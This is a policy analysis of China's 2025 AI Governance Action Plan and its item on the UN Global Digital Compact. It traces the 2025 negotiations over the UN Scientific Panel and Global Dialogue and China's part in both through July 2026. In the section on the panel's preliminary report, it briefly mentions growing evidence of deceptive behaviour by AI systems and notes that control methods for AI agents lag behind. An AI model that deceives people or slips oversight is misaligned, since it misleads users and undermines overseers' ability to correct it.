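# China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and the UN Global Digital Compact

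## What does the Action Plan say about the Global Digital Compact?

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is a Chinese policy document on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence together. The World AI Conference, a yearly gathering of officials, companies and researchers in Shanghai, published it on 26 July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the English text the same day. Its 13 items cover topics including data centres, open-source software, energy use and safety testing. Item 11 is the one about the United Nations, and has three sentences under the heading "Jointly implementing the Global Digital Compact". The Compact is a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology from September 2024.

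In those three sentences, China calls on countries to fulfil the Compact's commitments, treat the UN as the "main channel" of governance, and get two new UN bodies on AI running soon. The opening endorsement covers the whole Compact, but the details that follow concern only development, sovereignty and the two bodies. They don't mention the Compact's commitments on human rights or on the role of companies, researchers and civil society.

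### What the Compact commits states to

The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as the first annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), its resolution 79/1. The Compact's aims include closing all digital divides (gaps between and within countries in access to digital technology) and strengthening international governance of AI. It also aims for a digital space that "respects, protects and promotes human rights", as the UN summarised it in *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*.

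States decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), with regionally balanced membership, to assess the evidence on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also decided to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), which would bring together governments and "all relevant stakeholders" alongside existing UN meetings. They left the details of how both would work to later negotiations.

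None of this legally binds states. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, and the Compact has no ratification process or penalties. A government that endorses it makes a political promise. Under the Compact's closing paragraphs, states will review it at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General is to supply a progress report, and "all stakeholders" are to have a meaningful part in the review.

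The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, despite disagreement among states. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, more than ten states had broken silence on the Compact before the summit. This means they objected before the deadline after which the draft would have counted as agreed. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact. The UN had circulated the amendment two days earlier under the title of the draft it was meant to change, *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The amendment would have had the Assembly reaffirm that decisions among governments drive the UN, and that the UN must stay out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. In its news report, the United Nations (2024) interpreted this as reducing the role of civil society and business.

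China did not sponsor the amendment, which Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria put forward. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. China did not vote against the motion, but it may have supported it, abstained or not voted, because the United Nations' account of the meeting names the opponents but not the abstainers. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Russia then distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact.

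China and Russia wanted some of the same things, including decision-making by governments and respect for sovereignty. But China did not join Russia's last-minute fight over these two points in September 2024, perhaps partly because African states led the other side. Ten months later, China included both in item 11 of its Action Plan.

### China's own proposals, 2023 and 2024

By then China had been putting forward texts on AI governance for almost a year. In November 2025 it submitted the main ones to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Chinese and English, which makes changes in the wording easy to see (China, 2025).

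The series starts with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. In it, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a complaint evidently about the United States. Its position on the UN was fairly modest. It supported discussions within the UN framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI, but did not yet use the phrase "main channel".

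On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly then adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries obtain the computing power, skills, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The UN General Assembly's draft of 25 June listed 28 sponsors, including Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan but no Western states. By the day of adoption there were more than 140, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and the United States supported the text. That March, China had co-sponsored the American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which is also non-binding.

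China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the resolution was also meant to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, because the UN is "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". The text adopted by a consensus that included the United States is more limited. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), known as resolution 78/311, supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but it does not extend that phrase to governance or give the UN primacy over other forums in making rules for AI.

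Three days later, at the 2024 Shanghai conference, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance used the stronger phrase, supporting "the role of the United Nations as the main channel". On 27 September 2024, five days after the Assembly adopted the Compact, China issued its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. In it, the Chinese government promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and said it was ready to work with others on carrying out the results of the UN summit.

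### A plan without signatories

The 2025 conference ran from 26 to 28 July and drew over 1,200 participants from 30 countries, according to Maldives Voice's *China launches global AI governance plan, calls for multilateral cooperation* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened it. The United States had published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July, so the press compared the two documents.

The Action Plan's authorship is somewhat unclear. Formally, the conference issued it together with a high-level governmental meeting held alongside, and the text never defines its "we". In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption". In *A new paradigm*, an opinion piece for the state newspaper China Daily, Liu (2025) described the plan as a joint initiative of China and "global partners". But the text lists no signatories,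 and China has since handled the plan as its own. On 30 July, in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, Fu (2025) asked for the plan to be circulated as a General Assembly document and presented it as further follow-up to the Compact. The November 2025 submission to the UN commission, which includes the plan, is titled "Contribution by China". It seems fair to read the plan as Chinese policy that other governments heard and perhaps commented on.

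Circulation at the UN gave the plan a document number but no legal force. Any member state can have a letter distributed this way, and the Assembly did not vote on the contents. Even if it had legal force, the plan would be hard to enforce. It calls on "all parties" to act, and most of its English sentences begin with "We need to". Most of the Chinese sentences have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy writing but makes it even less clear who should do what. The plan sets no deadlines, specifies no sums of money and assigns no duties to any government or agency. Item 12, on capacity-building, comes closest to assigning a duty, since it encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing countries. China is one of those leading countries, but the item contains no Chinese pledge comparable to the previous year's pledge of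 ten workshops.

The Action Plan's tone is also softer. It omits the 2023 complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures, and keeps only a line in item 2 about reducing "technology barriers".

### Item 11, clause by clause

The Action Plan's first sentence on the Compact is its strongest endorsement, stating that countries need to "actively fulfill the commitments" in the Pact for the Future and the Compact. It includes no reservation and doesn't mention national circumstances, so on a literal reading China endorsed everything in both documents, including the parts the plan never mentions again.

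The second sentence opens with the UN as "main channel". The Chinese is 坚持以联合国为主渠道, literally "persist in taking the UN as the main channel". The verb "persist", which the English version drops, presents the idea as an established position. The phrase is a fixed one. It was in the Shanghai Declaration, and Ma used it in his speech on the day the plan came out. *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (Jiang and Jiang, 2026), a journal article on the UN's part in AI governance, puts it in quotation marks in its title. "Main" is a fair translation, and it does not mean "only". Ma used the phrase while presenting China's proposal for a separate World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which he said would complement the UN's efforts.

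Item 11 then states the purpose of the UN's work, which is to help developing countries "bridge the digital divide" and achieve fair and inclusive development. This follows the Compact closely, but closing digital divides is one of several objectives in the Compact and the only goal that China spells out for the UN's work in item 11.

The same sentence ends by describing the system China wants, "an inclusive and fair multilateral global digital governance system". In this field, "multilateral" means that governments settle matters among themselves, as opposed to "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, technical experts and civil society also take part. The system is to comply with international law and respect national sovereignty and "developmental differences". This last phrase could refer to how rich countries are or to the path of development they have chosen, and the second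 reading would give a government more room to decline outside standards. The Chinese phrase, 发展差异, is equally ambiguous. The UN's Spanish translators chose the first meaning, differences in the degree of development.

In the third sentence, China supports the "establishment and early operation" of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Chinese for "early operation", 尽早运行, means "to start operating as soon as possible". In July 2025, governments had not yet agreed how either body would work. They agreed on this a month later in resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August, again without a vote, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025) recorded.

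In the Chinese version of that sentence, the panel is the "international AI scientific panel", without the word for "independent". This is probably shorthand, since the English version has the full name. More importantly, according to item 11, the two bodies exist to "facilitate meaningful discussions" on governance, especially on the safe, fair and inclusive development of AI. That describes the Global Dialogue well enough, but the Scientific Panel's job under the Compact is to assess evidence, including evidence of risk, which item 11 doesn't mention.

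### What item 11 leaves out

The words "human rights" do not appear in item 11 or anywhere else in the Action Plan. The closest phrase is in item 12, which refers to the "digital and intelligent rights and interests of women and children". The Compact, by contrast, includes respect for human rights in one of its headline objectives and makes specific commitments under that objective, including one to refrain from internet shutdowns.

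The Action Plan does not mention human rights, though it covers them implicitly, because its opening sentence takes in all of the Compact's commitments and the international law that item 11 invokes includes human rights treaties. The pattern across China's texts suggests that the omission is a choice. The 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the capacity-building plan of September 2024 do not mention human rights either; the Initiative refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity". Resolution 78/311, which China also proposed, recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its first lines and calls for respect for human rights in two of its operative paragraphs. China needed other governments to agree to the resolution, whereas it could draft the other texts much as it liked. It evidently accepts human-rights language when a consensus requires it, but otherwise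 leaves it out.

The multi-stakeholder side of the Compact is less clear-cut, because the Action Plan includes some provisions on it. Item 13's English heading is "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". It supports platforms on which "relevant entities" take part together. It also encourages AI companies from different countries to talk to one another, and encourages think tanks to set up forums for exchange. Items 1 and 5 also welcome companies, universities and social organisations.

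The Chinese heading of item 13 is weaker than the English one. It uses 多方参与, "participation by many parties". The 2023 Initiative used 多利益攸关方, the direct equivalent of "multi-stakeholder", but that term appears nowhere in the Chinese text of the 2025 plan. Fu's letter lists Chinese and English as the plan's original languages, so neither version is merely a translation of the other. The difference may be no more than a drafter's preference, but the Chinese phrase is looser than "multi-stakeholder", which has a definite meaning in internet governance and implies that non-governmental groups share in decisions.

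Item 13 also proposes a limited role for these participants, who are to exchange experience, cooperate on applications and ethics, and keep in touch with regulators. It does not mention the UN, and item 11 does not mention companies, researchers or civil society. The plan therefore has governments building the rules at the UN while everyone else meets at conferences and on industry platforms. The Compact, by contrast, includes stakeholders in the Global Dialogue alongside governments.

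## What did China and its allies want from the two UN bodies, and what did they get?

Governments spent most of 2025 deciding how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. China took part through the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. The bloc mainly wanted governments to run the Scientific Panel, roughly as they run the UN's climate panel, but it did not get this. It did better on capacity-building and on the choice of experts. China seems to have published nothing of its own on the panel's design, so it is hard to tell how much China itself cared about these points.

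### Eight months of drafts

Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, led the talks as co-facilitators. The President of the General Assembly appointed them in November 2024, and they chaired the first meeting on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). They consulted governments, wrote the drafts and looked for a text that nobody would block.

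On 28 February they circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline of what they had heard. It described a panel of independent experts, a selection committee to oversee nominations, and a dialogue with "connected" tracks for governments and for everyone else. A "zero draft", the first full text, followed on 19 March. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of that draft from 1 April to 12 May, and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

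*Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025), which accompanied the fourth revision, gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object and called the text "this final draft". China published its Action Plan nine days later, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution, so item 11 of the plan endorsed a nearly settled design.

The text wasn't quite finished, though. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, among the negotiating documents, and the adopted text differs from the fourth in a few places that mattered to the bloc. Presumably at least one government had objected. Item 11 contains no position on the points that were still open.

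### What the bloc asked for

The bloc's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define the questions the IPCC examines, review its draft reports and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts remain responsible for the evidence and conclusions. Oweke, who puts the bloc's membership at 134, represented it in UN negotiations on AI before moving to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

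On 19 February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) asked for much the same arrangement for AI. The panel would have a plenary of government representatives and a leadership bureau elected by member states, with fair representation for each region. Independent experts in working groups would do the scientific work and write annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports. They could also commission studies to fill gaps in knowledge, particularly for developing countries.

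The bloc wanted the Global Dialogue to have two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and one for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. It expected the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks".

The Group of 77 was blunter in its 14 March response to the elements paper. It "strongly" rejected the selection committee, which it considered unnecessary if states elected the bureau. It also rejected "connected" tracks because it thought governments should lead policy discussions. It saw no need for a high-level review of either body and wanted both to keep their focus on sustainable development.

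The bloc also opposed using the Dialogue to combine existing UN meetings, because it feared the Dialogue would become a mere "coordination mechanism". It was less worried about holding the Dialogue next to another event, and in February had suggested "aligning with key UN meetings". But it did not want a yearly meeting to move from city to city, because it thought this would make it harder for developing countries to take part.

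### What the resolution provides

The final terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Here is how they compare with the bloc's demands:

| What the bloc wanted | What resolution 79/325 provides | Did the bloc get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plenary of governments over the panel | No plenary; the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views | No |
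| A bureau that member states elect | The panel elects its own two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs | No |
| No selection committee | The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them | Yes, though states don't elect the leadership |
| Fair representation of regions at all levels | "Balanced geographic representation"; at most two members per nationality or affiliation; one co-chair from a developing country | Mostly |
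| Annual reports, quarterly digests, special reports and new studies | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs, all based on existing research | Partly |
| A focus on sustainable development | Development goals and digital divides frame the Dialogue, but its topics include safety, human rights and human oversight | Partly |
| A separate government track in the Dialogue | A multi-stakeholder plenary meeting with a high-level governmental segment | No |
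| Policy recommendations from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary each year, and consultations on "common understandings" after two rounds | Mostly not |
| A Dialogue with its own identity and a fixed location | Up to two days a year beside existing UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York | Partly |
| No high-level review | The Assembly "may" decide during its 82nd session whether the terms of both bodies continue | Mostly not |

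The largest loss for China and its allies was the plenary of member states. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary decides such things as how to prepare and approve a report. Governments can comment on the AI panel's work in the General Assembly, but they don't approve its reports or set its rules. The resolution also contains few rules of procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution, so the panel's leaders have to write the procedures.

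The bloc did better on membership. The 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, but the Assembly has to appoint them. This gives states some say over the list as a whole, which they voted on in February 2026. The limit of two members per nationality applies to both China and the United States. It probably helps smaller countries most, since a panel chosen on expertise alone could easily have drawn heavily on those two.

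The bloc got plenty of language on capacity-building but no guaranteed money. The Global Dialogue is to discuss developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and the Assembly "encourages" UN agencies to provide tailored help. But the Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and any help with travel costs depends on voluntary contributions. Donors' contributions will be public, which meets the bloc's request for transparent funding. The text leaves out the fellowships and training programmes that the bloc proposed in March.

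The resolution also excludes military uses of AI from the work of both bodies. The bloc didn't ask for this in its February or March statements, though it fits with a focus on sustainable development. Critics include two Chinese scholars, Jiang and Jiang, who accept that civilian AI is an easier place to start but warn that such a "minimum" consensus could hold back effective governance. Many AI systems also have both civilian and military uses, and it isn't obvious how the panel could assess the risks of the civilian uses without touching on the military ones.

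### How the plenary disappeared

The co-facilitators did try to give governments a formal role. Their March text split the panel into an Expert Committee of 20, which the Secretary-General would appoint, and an Advisory Committee of 40, which the General Assembly would elect. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, the Expert Committee would have overseen all the panel's outputs, while the Advisory Committee would only have contributed to them.

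The first revision, on 15 May, came closer to the bloc's model than any other version. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), it contained a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A 20-member committee would appoint the experts. The plenary would elect half of that committee from states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half. This still fell short of the bloc's demands because governments would not have elected the panel's leadership directly.

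The second revision, which the United Nations published on 4 June, no longer included the plenary or the committee. The Secretary-General would instead put a "closed list" of 40 names to the Assembly. The co-facilitators also added the word "non-prescriptive" to the description of the panel's report, so that the experts would assess evidence without telling governments what to do.

Almost nobody seems to have liked this version. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a civil society commentary from 17 June, called it a "clear regression" because it dropped the independent appointment committee and made the process more state-centred. The Group of 77 and China had lost its plenary, and the commentary reported that the bloc could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that would do more to help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws.

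The co-facilitators then moved towards the bloc's position but did not bring back the plenary. In the third revision, published on 24 June, they added balanced geographic representation, the limit of two experts per nationality, more detail on capacity-building and a second yearly exchange with the General Assembly. They took some of this back on 17 July. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* applied the limit to institutions instead of nationalities and no longer required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to states' nominations. The Assembly's final text has both limits and restores the weight given to states' nominations. These changes, made after the Action Plan came out, were useful gains for the bloc.

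At the adoption on 26 August, the Group of 77, which Kenya had represented over the eight months, said it had shown "considerable flexibility". It listed its core priorities as capacity-building, meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". It no longer listed a plenary or an elected bureau.

### Paragraph 8 and the "common understandings"

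Paragraph 8 of the resolution includes the bloc's wish for a clear outcome. The dispute was over whether the Global Dialogue should only produce summaries of the discussion or also lead to a text that governments negotiate and agree on.

The second revision would only have given AI governance its own chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. The far more ambitious third revision called for two new co-facilitators to hold consultations on a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before the review. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration that governments would negotiate as an input to the review and that other stakeholders could endorse.

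The final wording is weaker still. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas". These understandings will feed into the Compact's review, but they need not take the form of a declaration, and the Assembly has not committed to adopting them. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this as the most significant change from the fourth revision and notes that the earlier idea of a resolution was contentious in the talks.

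CADE does not name the governments that objected. Civil society groups had also argued against the idea, and in June Global Partners Digital urged that the Dialogue avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes". The bloc still kept consultations among governments that aim to reach agreement, with other stakeholders contributing. This is the closest the resolution comes to the government-led track that the bloc wanted, and to the "multilateral" system that China describes in item 11.

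### Should governments or experts control the panel?

The bloc argued for state control partly on grounds of legitimacy. In March it called for a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", with defined roles for governments and scientists. Governments are more likely to act on a report if they helped choose its questions and had a chance to comment on it. The IPCC offers some support for this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar process under a leading machine-learning conference, attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments' close involvement in choosing experts and setting the scope, combined with protection for the scientists' independence.

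The other argument for a plenary was that it would give poor countries a voice, which can mean a role for their governments or for their experts. Regional balance and the limit per nationality give their experts a role without a plenary. A plenary would add power for governments, including those of the United States and China.

Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union at the adoption, said the EU had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence and a multi-stakeholder Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. According to Oweke, Global North countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", while developing countries wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration. The developing countries had sought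 much more than this in their early statements, so Oweke may be describing a later fallback position.

The IPCC's record also gives reasons to limit governments' role. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, given the commercial and geopolitical interests involved. An IPCC assessment also takes six to seven years, whereas the Scientific Panel has to report every year, and a plenary of governments would struggle to approve a text that quickly.

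On balance, the case against giving a plenary power over the panel's reports looks stronger than the case for it. The case against having a plenary at all is weaker, because the one proposed in the first revision could discuss the panel's work and give input but had no stated power to approve its findings.

Governments agreed more easily on protecting the panel from technology companies. In the second revision, the co-facilitators only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but from the third revision onwards candidates had to. Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and money, according to Oweke. The resolution therefore bars UN employees from the panel and spreads support for it across the UN system.

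### China's own position

China's public statements from the period cover other subjects. On 6 May 2025, between two readings of the zero draft, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at an event on AI capacity-building. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025), he described training seminars for over 180 participants from more than 40 countries and a group of friendly states that China had set up with Zambia. He supported "the central role of the UN" in AI governance but did not mention a plenary, a bureau or the selection of experts.

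The UN's account of the adoption meeting includes Iraq's statement on behalf of the bloc but no separate one from China. A month later, Ma called the resolution "a significant step forward in global AI governance" and praised the Secretary-General and the co-facilitators, without complaining about the missing plenary.

China may have pressed for state control in private and let the bloc speak for it, which would have made the demand look less Chinese. Or it may have cared more about getting the two bodies started at the UN than about who ran them. The public record fits the second explanation slightly better, since in July China asked for an early start without setting conditions on the design. But the bloc also spoke in China's name, and its demands match China's long-standing preference for decisions among governments, so there is little reason to think China disagreed with them.

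## What have the two bodies done, and what has China done in them?

Both bodies are now running, as China asked in item 11. The Scientific Panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva a few days later. China has supported both throughout. It voted for the panel's members, sent a minister to Geneva and asked for capacity-building in nearly every statement. But it made its most concrete promise of the year, 5,000 training places for developing countries, at its own conference in Shanghai.

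### The launch in New York

The UN formally launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly settled its terms. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke for China. He took five principles from the Global Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's new programme for reforming international institutions, and applied them to AI. Ma listed them as follows:

1. Sovereign equality. Every country has the right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it, so governance cannot be "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".
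2. The international rule of law. Countries should uphold the UN Charter, resist stretching the concept of national security too far, and keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".
3. Multilateralism. The UN is the main channel, and countries should gradually align their development strategies, rules and technical standards.
4. A people-centred approach. AI should advance human civilisation and let all countries share in the benefits.
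5. Real actions. China "will take concrete steps" to carry out the Compact and the 2024 resolution on capacity-building.

This was blunter than the Action Plan, released two months earlier. The remarks about national security and hegemony resemble China's 2023 complaints about the United States, which the plan left out.

The fifth principle is a direct promise on the Compact, but Ma didn't name any new step China would take to keep it. He pointed to existing work, such as AI training for developing countries, and to an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative China had announced two days before. He also didn't mention the Compact's human rights commitments, and his "people-centred" principle is mostly about countries and their development.

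### The vote on the panel's members

The Scientific Panel had more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reviewed them, and the Secretary-General then recommended 40, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The General Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia.

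The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States also complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to a state-owned bank.

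Two of the 40 members are Chinese, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian is a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Associated Press also described Song as dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is probably a mistake for a post within the university. Two members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are from the United States, which voted against the list. All 40 serve until 11 February 2029.

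After the vote, China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". China also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. The Group of 77 regretted that there had been a vote, and asked for advice that would help ensure "fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI".

European states had other concerns. The EU called on the panel's members to uphold its independence. The United Kingdom urged them to agree on how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

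These requests are compatible, but China's doesn't quite suit the panel, which summarises existing research. The panel has no money for computing centres or scholarships, so the most it can do for capacity-building is study where the gaps are and which remedies work. In practice, China was asking for influence over the panel's agenda, which is roughly why the bloc had wanted a plenary of governments.

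### The preliminary report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains that it covers:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
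- uses in society, such as research, health care, teaching and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, along with effects on wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and information
- personal and cultural flourishing, including autonomy and the safety of children
- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

The panel's main concern is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to act if they wait until the evidence is clear. In the press release, Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. This warning is much stronger than anything item 11 says about risk.

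*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

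The computing figures support the case that China and the bloc make for capacity-building, because they show how little is left for countries other than the United States and China. But they also imply that China has more of this computing power than all the remaining countries combined. China speaks at the UN as a member of the developing world, but on this measure it is far closer to being one of the two powers that the rest depend on.

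The panel made capacity-building a core issue only in part. It found that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, including infrastructure, talent and public institutions, as well as from unequal access to the technology. That is close to the bloc's view. But none of the seven domains is devoted to capacity-building, and neither are the upcoming thematic briefs that Tanner and colleagues list, which cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

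The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. The resolution had already called for "non-prescriptive" reports, so they were following their instructions fairly strictly. Without recommendations, neither China nor the United States can cite the panel as endorsing its policy.

### Is the panel independent?

On 8 July, a week after the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. They argued, in the words of the title, that the report "does not establish its independence". The panel does not seem to have replied publicly.

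Chinese coverage of the Geneva meeting gives another reason to ask how independent the panel's members are. They serve in a personal capacity, but China Electronics News' *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), which drew on the industry ministry's account, described the Chinese scientists on the panel as one would describe members of a delegation. It reported that they had given a systematic presentation of China's achievements in AI, its experience of governance and its international contributions.

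According to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), Song presented the theme of management, governance and reliability. He argued that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, and that AI agents have widened this gap. He also argued that open-source AI offers these countries a way to meet local needs, and said that China was systematically advancing capacity-building through UN platforms.

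Most of this is a reasonable scientific argument, and the praise for China may be Song's honest opinion. The ministry also had its own reasons to present the scientists as advocates for China. Nothing in these accounts shows that either Chinese member slanted the report, and 38 other people worked on it. Still, any panel member who promotes his own government's record while presenting the panel's findings makes it harder for outsiders to trust the panel.

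### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue, which can't make binding decisions, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The higher figures may count registrations instead of attendance.

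China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, to the Dialogue. The United States had voted against the panel and called the Dialogue an overreach. It still took part, but at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office.

The discussions had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. They followed six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first.

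Capacity-building is a Chinese priority, but governments in general also asked for it, presumably because most of them represent developing countries. This helps explain why the two sides fought so hard in 2025 over who would take part. A meeting of governments alone would probably have leaned towards capacity-building, while one that includes other participants gives safety more weight.

The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests, though. Urvashi Aneja, founder of a research studio in Goa, told the meeting that one of the least-discussed divides was "the lack of oversight capacity", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Song made much the same point. A country that cannot test an AI system has a capacity problem and a safety problem, and training its regulators would help with both.

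### What China offered in Geneva

In his opening speech, Li repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. He offered to help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technology and services, to cooperate on open-source innovation, and to work towards a governance framework and standards with broad support. The account in China Electronics News mentions no training programme, number of places or sum of money.

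Eleven days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, as Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reported. He also offered to help 30 countries use a Chinese early-warning system for severe weather. These promises fit the Compact's aims, but China didn't make them through either UN body, and neither body has a stated role in checking whether China keeps them.

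China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on divides between countries. Like Li, he asked governments to keep the UN as the main channel and to focus on capacity-building. He also defined digital sovereignty as countries being able to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a state's control over data, networks and rules on its own territory. Jia's definition is about a country's freedom to buy from China, and seems to be a response to American pressure on countries not to.

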